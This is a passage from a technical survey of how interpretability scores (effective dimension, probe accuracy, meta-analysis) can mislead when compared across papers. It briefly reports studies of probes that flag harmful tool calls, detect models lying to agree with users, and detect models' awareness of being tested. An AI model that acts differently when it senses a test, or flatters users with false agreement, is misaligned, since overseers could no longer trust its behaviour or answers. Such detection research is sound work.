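Gulati and colleagues also use plain singular values, and their formula looks like the one that gave 2.33. But they apply it to a *cross-covariance* matrix, which records how two sets of numbers vary together. If the two sets were identical, this would be an ordinary covariance matrix, and the formula would give 1.52. A reader therefore has to check both the formula and the matrix it uses. Balduzzi's formula gives 1.52 for the data matrix in the example, but applying it to the covariance matrix by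 mistake would square the eigenvalues and give 1.06.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) calls a form of the participation ratio "intrinsic dimension", which would be 2 for the circle. It lists "concentration ratio", "effective dimension" and "effective sample size" as other names for the same function.

Effective dimension scores can also differ in scale. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) reports a participation ratio of 0.18 for the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and 0.5 for random wiring. A count of directions can't be below 1, so these numbers must be fractions of the maximum. With 18,028 neurons, 0.18 corresponds to about 3,200 dimensions.

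Clark and colleagues also define their own "effective rank" for networks they build by adding random patterns of connections. If the effective rank is x, the participation ratio of the squared singular values is x / (1 + 2x). In such a network, a participation ratio of 0.18 corresponds to an effective rank of 0.28. Readers can convert between these two scores using published results, but only if the network follows this model.

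### Small samples make the dimension look smaller

Ten activation vectors can't vary in more than nine directions around their mean, even if the model uses hundreds. Estimates from small samples are therefore too low, and the problem persists well beyond tiny samples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio:

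1 / (sample value) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / (true value)

P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of neurons or units that the researcher observes. The rule assumes that all three numbers on the right are large and that the activation vectors have similar lengths. If the true value is 50 and the researcher observes 100 neurons out of a very large population, the rule gives these results:

| Inputs | Sample participation ratio |
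|---|---|
| 25 | 14 |
| 200 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 33 |

More inputs alone can't bring the score to 50, because the sample still lacks most of the neurons.

The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages over combinations of inputs and neurons. The error arises because the usual calculation includes combinations in which the same input or neuron appears twice. With 10 inputs, a tenth of all ordered pairs match an input with itself, compared with a thousandth when there are 1,000. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over combinations of distinct inputs and distinct neurons. A small bias remains because they divide one estimate by another.

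On simulated data with a true dimension of 50 and some added noise, the corrected score stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, while the usual score did not. A further correction for noisy recordings requires two recordings of the same neurons' responses to the same inputs.

They also tried the method on Llama 3, a language model, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They observed all 4,096 units of each layer, so only the sample of sentences was incomplete, and correcting only for the limited sample of sentences worked as well as the full correction. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual score was far too low. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards, but finer differences between layers were visible in the corrected score.

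This bias can reverse the ranking of layers from different papers. Suppose one paper reports a participation ratio of 20 from 40 inputs, another reports 25 from 100 inputs, and both use very wide layers. By the rule, the true values are about 1 / (1/20 − 1/40) = 40 and 1 / (1/25 − 1/100) = 33, so the first layer probably has the higher dimension despite its lower published score.

Computing each score from the same number of samples removes the most obvious unfairness. *NeuroLens*, which tracks recordings of brain activity over many days, therefore uses the same number of trials from each day. But the differences between scores can still be smaller than the true differences. With 50 inputs and very many units, true dimensions of 50 and 200 would appear as 25 and 40.

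Counts of components have a similar problem. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* estimates how many directions hold 95% of the variation in the gradients of three larger language models, and gets about 96, 100 and 107. These estimates use 200 pieces of text per model, compared with 2,000 for the smaller models. At 200, the leading directions differed too much between two halves of the sample for the paper to treat the counts as stable properties of the models, so it calls them "sample effective ranks".

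### Centring, rescaling and pooling

The eigenvalues depend on how researchers preprocess the activity. They usually centre it by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. If they skip this step, the average activation vector counts as variation, which can raise or lower the score. In the example, an average vector of squared length 90 along the first direction would change the eigenvalues from 8, 1, 1 to 98, 1, 1 and lower the participation ratio from 1.52 to 1.04. An average vector of squared length 7 along the third direction would instead change them to 8, 1, 8 and raise the ratio to 2.24.

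Researchers can also subtract each input's average over the units. Chun and colleagues call the resulting score *neuron dimensionality*, and the score with the usual centring *task dimensionality*. The two generally differ. For example, if an input makes every unit more active by the same amount, subtracting the average over units removes that change, while the usual centring keeps it. Chun and colleagues recommend task dimensionality for studying how a network represents a set of inputs, and neuron dimensionality for studying how the neurons' responses vary together.

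Some researchers also divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which is called *z-scoring*. If the eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 were the variances of three uncorrelated units, z-scoring would turn them into 1, 1 and 1. Seven of the eight scores in the worked table would then be 3, and the ridge degrees of freedom would be 1.5. The scores would no longer reflect that one unit varies far more than the others.

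Pooling groups of inputs can lower or raise the effective dimension score. Suppose two groups of activation vectors each have eigenvalues 1, 1 and 1, so each has a participation ratio of 3. If the distance between their averages adds 7 to the variance along the first direction, the pooled eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, and the pooled ratio is 1.52. Now suppose the groups have the same average, but the first varies only along one direction and the second only along a perpendicular one. Each has a ratio of 1, but if the groups are the same size and have equal variances, the pooled ratio is 2.

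For Llama 3, Chun and colleagues calculated the dimension separately for each of nine languages and then averaged the results. Pooling the languages would have measured a different quantity, because it would have included the differences between languages. *Intention Collapse* averages over layers, weighting each layer by its variance. If a layer with a dimension of 10 has nine times the variance of a layer with a dimension of 100, their weighted average is 19, while their plain average is 55.

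### When the measures agree

Many studies test only whether dimension rises or falls, and the choice of formula often doesn't change the result. Ratzon and Barak compared four measures for their regression matrix, and all four fell as the task required predictions further ahead, up to a quarter of the size of the environment. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed their prompts to get more varied responses from language models, both effective rank and participation ratio rose.

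Anyone with the eigenvalues can check whether different measures must agree on which of two spectra is lower-dimensional. The check compares the share of variance in each spectrum's largest component, largest two, largest three and so on. If one spectrum's share is never higher than the other's, then the stable rank, the participation ratio, the entropy measure on eigenvalues and the number of components needed to reach a fixed share of variance can't rank it as lower-dimensional. If each spectrum has the higher share at some point, these measures can disagree.

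This happens when a spectrum has one large eigenvalue and a long tail of small ones:

| Score | Eigenvalues 50 and 50 | Eigenvalue 80 and twenty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.25 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1.56 |
| Exponential of entropy | 2 | 3.00 |
| Participation ratio of singular values | 2 | 8.38 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 2 | 11 |

The second spectrum has fewer dimensions by the first two scores and more by the other three. The scores disagree because they give different weight to the tail, so more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Researchers have a reason to prefer the participation ratio if they suspect that the tail is mostly noise, and entropy if they think that rare, weak directions carry information.

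A score near 2 can also occur when there is only one main direction. Schaeffer and colleagues used the exponential of entropy to count the metaphors in language models' responses to "Write a metaphor about time". Among responses that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, but 85.1% of them compared time to a river, and no second metaphor was common.

Even when spectral measures agree with each other, they may not measure the property a study is about. Schaeffer and colleagues converted responses on 12 topics into vectors and ranked the topics from least to most diverse. "Time" ranked first by the total variance within each model's responses, but 11th by effective rank and 12th by participation ratio, because the small differences among the river metaphors in its responses pointed in many directions. Dividing every eigenvalue by 100 makes the responses much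 more alike but leaves both of these scores unchanged, so Schaeffer and colleagues used neither to judge how concentrated the responses were.

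## Comparing probe accuracy scores

Researchers can compute most scores for effective dimension from a spectrum of internal activity alone, but a probe also needs labels. Its accuracy depends on the model, the source of the labels, and how researchers train and test the probe. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for the same property of the same model, and a single probe can have several accuracies, depending on how researchers test it.

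In the study Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, report, the language models can call software tools, for example to filter job applications. Their probe predicts whether a model is about to propose a harmful call. Building it took seven choices, which together fill in most of the six-item specification:

| Choice | Common options | Tool-calling probe |
|---|---|---|
| Label source | A benchmark, language-model judges, an experiment on the model | At least two of three language-model judges agree |
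| Layer | Fixed in advance, or the best on some data | The best of all layers |
| Token | The last token of the prompt or response, or an average | The last token of the prompt |
| Type of probe | Difference of means, linear, small neural network | Linear |
| Training and test split | By example, by fact or question, by data set | By family of related requests |
| Decision threshold | 0.5, or tuned | 0.5 |
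| Score | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUROC | Accuracy and balanced accuracy |

### Three accuracies for one probe

For Qwen3.5-9B, the probe has an accuracy of 93.83% and a *balanced accuracy* of 96.91%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe responses the probe flags and the share of safe responses it leaves alone. Always guessing "safe" would give a higher accuracy, 99.92%, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

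All three figures describe the same 2,560 responses, of which 2 were unsafe. The probe must have caught both, because missing either one would have limited its balanced accuracy to 75%, and the reported figure is higher. An accuracy of 93.83% means the probe made 158 errors, which must all be false alarms.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (2 + 2,400) / 2,560 | 93.83% |
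| Always guessing "safe" | 2,558 / 2,560 | 99.92% |
| Balanced accuracy | (2/2 + 2,400/2,558) / 2 | 96.91% |

The probe reads the model's activity before the response begins, so it must classify every response to a prompt the same way. Bonás and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 80 prompts (16 scenarios in five languages), so the 160 responses the probe flagged are all the responses to five prompts. No probe that reads the activity at this point could exceed 99.92% accuracy, because flagging any prompt would correctly classify at most two unsafe responses and misclassify at least 30 safe ones.

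The researchers used balanced accuracy to choose a layer, and it is the more sensible of the two scores for that purpose. But it is fragile with only two unsafe responses, since missing one would have cut it from 96.91% to 71.91%. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers redrew the families of requests at random 10,000 times. Because both unsafe responses came from the same family, 3,491 of the draws contained neither, which leaves balanced accuracy undefined. The researchers warn that the layer they chose for this model is less reliable than the others. Anyone who wanted to block the flagged responses would care most about the share that were unsafe, which was only 2 of 160, or 1.25%.

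The choice of score also changes how the models compare:

| Model | Unsafe responses | Accuracy | Always guessing the majority class | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 2,560 | 93.83% | 99.92% | 96.91% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 318 of 2,559 | 83.21% | 87.57% | 85.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,715 of 2,541 | 73.39% | 67.49% | 73.66% |

Qwen's probe has the highest balanced accuracy of the three, but its raw accuracy falls furthest below what always guessing the most common class would score. Only Llama's probe beats that baseline, mainly because its classes are the closest to equal in size.

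### Thresholds

A probe gives each example a score, and its accuracy depends on the threshold the researcher chooses for separating positives from negatives. *AUROC* doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose four true statements score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and four false ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.52 and 0.55. The AUROC is 1, but accuracy is only 75% with a threshold of 0.5 and 100% with a threshold of 0.58.

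*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports that a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 93.3% on simple statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols.

The accuracy tables in that study also mix two kinds of threshold. Probes use a fixed threshold of 0.5, while the other methods use the one that maximizes *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With equally common classes, a threshold tuned on the test examples can hardly give an accuracy below 50%, because flagging every example gives 50%. INSIDE, one of the other methods, has an accuracy of 52.8% on a set of tricky questions, even though its AUROC of 0.433 is worse than guessing.

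Since the tuned threshold favours the competing methods, it can't explain the probes' higher accuracy, but it makes the size of their lead hard to interpret. A more serious mismatch affects the AUROC scores as well as accuracy. The probes read the model's activity on an answer that the benchmark supplies, while INSIDE and the other sampling methods don't use that answer and measure how much the model's own answers vary. Aiersilan accepts that the two kinds of method address different questions, and attributes the competing methods' near-chance scores to the set-up.

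*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) shows more clearly how much tuning the threshold adds, because it evaluates each probe at both thresholds. The probes predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. Averaged over four models, accuracy is 70.3% at 0.5 and 73.3% at the Youden threshold, and AUROC is 0.775. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the question.

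Accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 is a fair test of a probe that someone will use as it is. Accuracy at a tuned threshold is closer to what the probe could achieve, provided the researcher tunes the threshold on separate data. AUROC is the easiest of the three to compare across papers, but users can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

### Labels and splits

The source of a probe's training labels partly determines what the probe detects. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how good a model's answers are. They trained some probes on labels from AlignScore, a program that checks answers against a reference text, and others on labels from a language-model judge, then tested all of them against AlignScore.

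The researchers use the *prediction-rejection ratio*. They discard the answers that the probe rates least reliable, a few at a time, and track the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means that the probe's ratings work as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 means that they work as well as discarding at random. The ratio is on a different scale from AUROC, so the two scores can't be compared in one table.

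For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was similar whether the training labels came from AlignScore (0.69) or the judge (0.66). For long answers, it was 0.39 with AlignScore labels and −0.08 with the judge's. The probe trained on the judge's labels did better when the judge also supplied the test labels. So a low score can mean that the training and test labels reflect different definitions of a good answer.

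Language-model judges are cheap and can label any text, but their labels differ from one judge to another. When Bonás and colleagues had Claude and Grok assess 952 responses from a larger Llama model, the verdicts differed on 59% of them. Benchmark labels are more consistent, but they usually apply to text that the probed model did not write.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) get their labels from an experiment instead. They copy the activity at one token of a model's written reasoning into a run where the model has to answer immediately, then label that activity by whether the answer is correct. This ties the label to the model's behaviour, but each label requires an extra run. Only 17% of the labels were positive for one model and 28% for the other, so always guessing "wrong" would be 83% and 72% accurate.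 They report AUROC for that reason.

The split between training and test data matters because examples are often related. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite exam questions in three other styles: a patient's question, a clinical note and colloquial English. They trained probes on the textbook style and measured how far AUROC fell on the others. An earlier version of the test included rewrites of the training questions, and AUROC fell by 0.053. It fell by 0.095 on facts that the probes had never seen in any style, so the overlap had hidden almost half of the drop.

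Aiersilan split the data by class rather than by fact. The simple statements include 200 true ones but draw on only 78 facts, so most facts in the test set must also appear in the training set. The AUROC of 1.00 may partly reflect memorization of those facts.

Splitting by data set makes the test harder still. The medical probes lost 0.12 AUROC on one new collection of exam questions and 0.21 on another. This split is the right test for a probe that will run on unfamiliar text, but failing it doesn't show that the model lacks a general representation of the property. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on five kinds of statement, such as definitions and ethical judgements. The probes worked across all five but scored only about 0.55 when the model was lying to agree with a user. A probe trained on all five kinds and the lies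 together did well on every one.

### Layers

A researcher who trains a probe at every layer has to pick one to report. Mishra and colleagues compared three rules, and measured the drop from textbook style to the other styles under each:

| Rule | Layer | Mean drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Per cell | The best for each model and style | 0.095 |
| Best mean | One per model, the best on average over all four styles | 0.080 |
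| Textbook-blind | One per model, the best on textbook style | 0.160 |

The per-cell rule gives every style its highest score, but it doesn't give the smallest drop, because it raises the textbook score too. It is useful for testing whether any layer holds the information, but it chooses layers using the same questions it then reports scores for, which biases the scores upwards. The best-mean rule suits a system that uses one fixed layer and whose developers have examples of every style. If they have only textbook examples, they can expect a drop of 0.160.

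The rule for choosing a layer affects the study's main comparison. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a new collection of questions lowers accuracy roughly twice as much as a new style, by 0.21 against 0.095. But the 0.21 comes from a layer chosen on textbook questions alone, and under that rule the drop for style is 0.160. They correctly point out that this is still smaller than 0.21, but it is larger than the 0.12 drop for the other collection. Under the same rule, then, a new style can lower accuracy more than a new collection does.

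Layers with similar probe scores on familiar data can have very different scores on unfamiliar data. In experiments by Stacey and colleagues, the ratio was 0.58 for probes on a middle layer and 0.52 for probes on the last layer when the training and test data came from the same source. When the training data came only from other tasks, the ratios fell to 0.25 and −0.05.

### Tokens

The same is true of tokens. Stacey and colleagues tried six ways of turning the activity at many tokens into one input for the probe, averaging the results over two models:

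| Activity that the probe reads | Same data set | Trained on other tasks only | Mean of two out-of-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Last token of the response | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Random token of the response | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Average over prompt and response | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
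| Average over the prompt | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

(The second out-of-distribution test, which only the last column includes, trains on a mixture of other data sets, some of them for the same task.)

On familiar data, averaging over the response had no advantage over using its last token. On other tasks, the last token did worse than a token picked at random. A likely reason is that activity at the end of a response reflects the format of a particular data set, while an average dilutes that effect. The last token of the prompt scores lower, but it is the only single-token option here that is available before the model starts writing, which a system for preventing harmful responses may need.

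Whether a paper reports a finding at all can depend on which tokens the probe's score comes from. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested whether probes can tell test questions from ordinary user requests. For the model Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in later layers. When the probe's score was averaged over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt.

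### Present, easy to read or used

Researchers cite probe accuracy as evidence that information is present in a model's activity, that it is easy to read there, or that the model uses it. These are three different properties, and the type of probe matters most for the first two.

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) explains why we learn little about a model just from finding that its activity contains some information. A sentence determines the grammatical roles of its words, and under a weak assumption a language model's activity retains all the information in the sentence. A powerful enough probe with enough data could therefore find the roles in almost any model, so its accuracy would reflect the sentence more than the model.

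Many researchers therefore use linear probes, which can only weight and add up the numbers in the activity. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is in a simple form. The argument for using a small neural network instead is that models need not store information linearly. The difference is often small. Switching to a neural network changed AUROC by at most 0.01 in Aiersilan's experiments and raised it by 0.037 on average in Mishra and colleagues' experiments. The simplest option, a *difference of means*, uses the line between the average activity of the two classes. In the medical study, its mean drop across styles was 0.075, slightly smaller than the linear probe's 0.095.

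#### Control tasks

Even a linear probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much, using probes that label each word's part of speech:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Dog", for instance, might always count as a verb.
2. Train the same type of probe to predict these labels. The labels have no linguistic logic, so the probe has to memorize them word by word.
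3. Subtract its accuracy on this *control task* from its accuracy on the real task. The result is the probe's *selectivity*.

They applied this to ELMo, a language model with two layers that take context into account, and to an untrained version of such a layer:

| Activity and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
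| First layer, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second layer, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its extra accuracy may come only from memorization. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to constrain probes at the time, did not improve selectivity.

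Ranking the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reverses their order. Probing the first layer gives accuracy 0.6 points higher, but probing the second gives selectivity 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the raw words, so a probe can identify a word there and map it to its usual part of speech. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on, however, their simplest probe was both more accurate and slightly more selective on the first layer.

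#### Does selectivity isolate the probe?

Control tasks are meant to measure what the probe learns by itself. If they measured only that, accuracy on them should stay the same regardless of which activations the probe reads. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this by resetting GPT-2's weights to random values. They tested two ordinary probes and their own method, which trains a sequence of vectors placed before the input so that the model itself outputs the label.

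| Method | Selectivity, trained model | Control task, trained model | Control task, random model | Real task, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 40.81 | 48.75% | 35.76% | 38.84% |
| Neural network probe | 24.43 | 69.58% | 45.71% | 47.89% |
| Prompting | 19.80 | 74.48% | 7.66% | 13.14% |

Control-task accuracy fell for all three methods, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. On the random model, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common part of speech (12.58%), which suggests that it learns the least by itself, although its selectivity suggests that it learns the most.

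This objection applies to the two ELMo layers. A layer loses selectivity when it makes words easy to recognize, even if the probe is not at fault. The 5.4-point gap is therefore good evidence that the layers store words differently, but weaker evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity is safer for choosing between ordinary probes on the same layer. The two controls in the table agree in that case, since the linear probe is more selective and also learns less from the random model.

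#### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues argue against picking a single probe. Maximizing accuracy favours powerful probes, which leads to the problem described above. But the simplest probes do best on a code that gives each word its own number and contains no context, so if we maximized simplicity instead, that code would represent grammar better by that standard than BERT, a trained language model.

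They propose training many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These form the *Pareto frontier*. The area under it, the *Pareto hypervolume*, summarizes a representation in one number. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1:

| Representation | Accuracy at complexity 0.2 | Accuracy at complexity 0.6 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 95% | 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.70 |
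| Second | 90% | 92% | 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.73 |

The second representation scores higher although its best accuracy is lower, because a simple probe can extract most of the information. The result depends on how a researcher measures complexity (one option is the probe's accuracy at memorizing shuffled labels) and on where the complexity scale ends. Pimentel and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve with the score. They also found little difference between BERT and much simpler representations on easy tasks such as labelling parts of speech, but a larger one on working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence.

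#### Whether the model uses the information

Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads takes an intervention, however well controlled the probe's accuracy score is. Ying and colleagues shifted a model's activations along the directions their truth probes had found. Shifting them along directions specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The general direction, which separates true from false across all the kinds, slightly reduced that relative confidence.

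A probe can also fail on activity that does influence the model's answers. On one set of questions about causes, the probe that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. But when they used the same labelled activity to build a direction for each question, and turned the model's activity towards it, the share of correct answers rose from 56% to 86%. This gain shows that a failed probe is poor evidence that activity has no influence. It doesn't reveal a general mechanism, because they built each direction from activity already known to produce the right answer to that question.

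Interventions also need care, because a direction can change a model's output when researchers push hard along it, even if it explains little of what the model does on its own. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing activity towards the "test" side of their probe made three models write more about being tested. On a judge's scale from 0 to 3, the largest rise was about 0.7 points in one model and 0.2 in another. Without a push, the probe's score for a prompt correlated at less than 0.19 with how much the model wrote about being tested.

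## Combining scores from different papers

Anyone who wants to know how well probes detect false statements in general, or whether larger models are harder to explain, needs results from more than one paper. The usual tool is a *meta-analysis*, a calculation that combines several studies into one estimate. It has five steps:

1. Choose one estimand that every study estimates.
2. Take from each study its estimate, y, and its standard error, SE, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with a new sample.
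3. Give each study the weight w = 1/SE². A study with a standard error of 1 then counts four times as much as one with a standard error of 2.
4. Compute the weighted average, Σwy / Σw.
5. Measure *heterogeneity*, the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. If k studies all estimate the same value, Q = Σw(y − average)² should be about k − 1. The score I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or 0 if that is negative, is roughly the share of the variation that chance does not explain.

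Combining scores first requires a precise definition of what each one measures. For ablations, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of some components as M(normal run) − M(run with their activity replaced by reference activity), averaged over the prompts for a behaviour, where M is a performance score. Two papers therefore estimate different quantities if they differ in the prompts, the components, M or the reference activity.

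The second step can also fail, because a meta-analyst cannot weight a score published without a standard error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on such scores when they are unstable can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

When one name covers several quantities, the first step fails, but the other four still produce numbers.

### An example with invented numbers

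Suppose six studies each report the explained variance of an autoencoder on a different model, all with a standard error of 1 point. Three use one formula and report 87, 88 and 89. The other three use another formula and report 60, 61 and 62. Suppose also that all six autoencoders are equally good, so the first formula would give about 88 for any of them and the second about 61.

The weighted average is 74.5, which describes none of the studies. Q is 1,097.5 where chance would produce about 5, so I² is 99.5%.

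Many analysts respond to a high I² by switching to a *random-effects model*. This model assumes the true value differs from study to study, as a drug's effect might differ between hospitals, and estimates the mean of those true values. It adds the variance between studies, τ² (218.5 here), to each study's squared standard error, so the weights become 1/(SE² + τ²).

| | Ordinary average | Random-effects model |
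|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Standard error | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 73.7 to 75.3 | 62.6 to 86.4 |

The wider interval still contains none of the six results. The model's 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from 30% to 119%, although explained variance can't exceed 100%.

The random-effects model can't fix the analysis because it changes only the weights and the uncertainty. A mean across hospitals can help someone choose a treatment, but a mean across two formulas depends on how many studies used each one. If five of the six studies had used the first formula, the combined estimate would be about 83.5, even with the same autoencoders.

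A high I² is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause, and noisy studies can produce a low I² even when the problem is present. If the standard errors were 15 points instead of 1, the same six results would give a Q of 4.9 and an I² of 0.

#### A false effect of model size

Analysts also respond to heterogeneity by looking for a *moderator*, a characteristic of the studies that accounts for their different results. If the three studies that used the first formula also happened to test larger models, larger models would appear to score 27 points higher, with a standard error of 0.8. The remaining Q would be 4, the value expected by chance, so model size would seem to explain all the heterogeneity. An analyst who didn't know about the different formulas would have good reason to believe this result.

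Partial overlap between model size and formula is enough to create a false effect of size. The false effect equals the gap between the formulas times the difference in how often large-model and small-model studies use the first one. If two of the three large-model studies and one of the three small-model studies used it, the false effect would be 27 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 9 points.

Scoring every model with the same procedure avoids combining scores that measure different quantities. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this for nine vision models in an experiment with human participants and found no effect of model size or data set size on interpretability.

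### What researchers have pooled so far

A few searches in December 2026 found no quantitative meta-analyses that pooled faithfulness scores, probe accuracies or sparse autoencoder scores, though a more thorough search might find some. The only quantitative meta-analyses found were of studies with human users. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) both combined studies of whether explanations help people make better decisions. Haag's meta-analysis covered 4,589 participants.

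*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system is and how much users trust it. Heterogeneity was high (I² = 78%). Atf and Lewis wrote that high heterogeneity can make a single combined estimate misleading, and chose a random-effects model to address it.

Atf and Lewis's model gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218 for the mean correlation, but their estimate of the variance between studies implies that the true correlations mostly lie between about 0 and 0.4. They count 60 studies that measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and 30 with methods such as interviews and observation. These different measures may explain some of the variation between studies, but Atf and Lewis don't report separate results for them.

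*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) suggests how much the choice of measure can matter. In its experiment, 189 people tried to choose the best ages for claiming US Social Security benefits in invented cases. During practice, one group got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and a third got none. In a later test, people who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied. A meta-analysis of "explanation quality" that took satisfaction from some studies and test errors from others would therefore average two different effects.

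### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Incompatible scores can also leave researchers with contradictory accounts of how a network works. One such dispute concerned networks that combine reorderings of five objects. The 120 possible reorderings form a *group*. The network receives two of them and has to output the one reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test every one.

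In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that networks turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and read the answer from the product. Two patterns predicted by this algorithm explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's outputs. The matrices for the two inputs and their product together explained 88% of the variance in most of that network's neurons. Only 11 of those percentage points came from the product, which is the only one of the three that the last step uses, but removing its contribution ruined the network's performance.

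Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort the reorderings into sets called *cosets*, such as all those that move object 1 to position 5, and that the network combines this information to identify the answer. Their score is the sum of the variances of a neuron's activity within each coset, divided by the total variance of its activity, so lower is better. In 228 networks, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below one millionth.

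The second paper also proves that the outputs of a network that counts shared cosets would correlate with the patterns in the first paper, so the 84.8% figure fits both accounts. It reports no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, which tracks only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the same task and found both properties in all the networks they examined. Both papers had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons together compute the answer. Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller explanation and tested it in four steps:

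1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
2. For each input, calculate how far the idealized network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from these.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must get these right.

The networks were 100% accurate. The coset account guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for every network. The new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, with a guarantee near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The coset account's 0% shows that the account left out much of what Wu and colleagues needed for a guarantee. It doesn't prove the account false, since they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a calculation.

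*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two papers as partly correct but incomparable because of inconsistent methods. Both papers studied the same task and type of network, so the main inconsistency was in what each group measured. The scores had different names, so this was not a pure case of one name for two formulas, but both groups used their scores as evidence that they had worked out the algorithm.

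Stander and colleagues report that it took "extensive effort" to understand why the two interpretations differed. Averaging the two scores, 84.8% and 99.2%, would not have helped. The third study made progress by holding explanations to a stricter standard than either score. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since used proofs instead of scores to study what such networks learn.

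### Missing evidence in 17 papers

Even when scores share a name, papers often lack the evidence that would justify combining them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, checked 17 influential language-technology papers that propose automatic measures of social concepts such as bias. They recorded whether each paper gave seven kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
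|---|---|---|---|
| A clear definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| The measure looks plausible on inspection | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| The score is stable | 11 | 4 | 2 |
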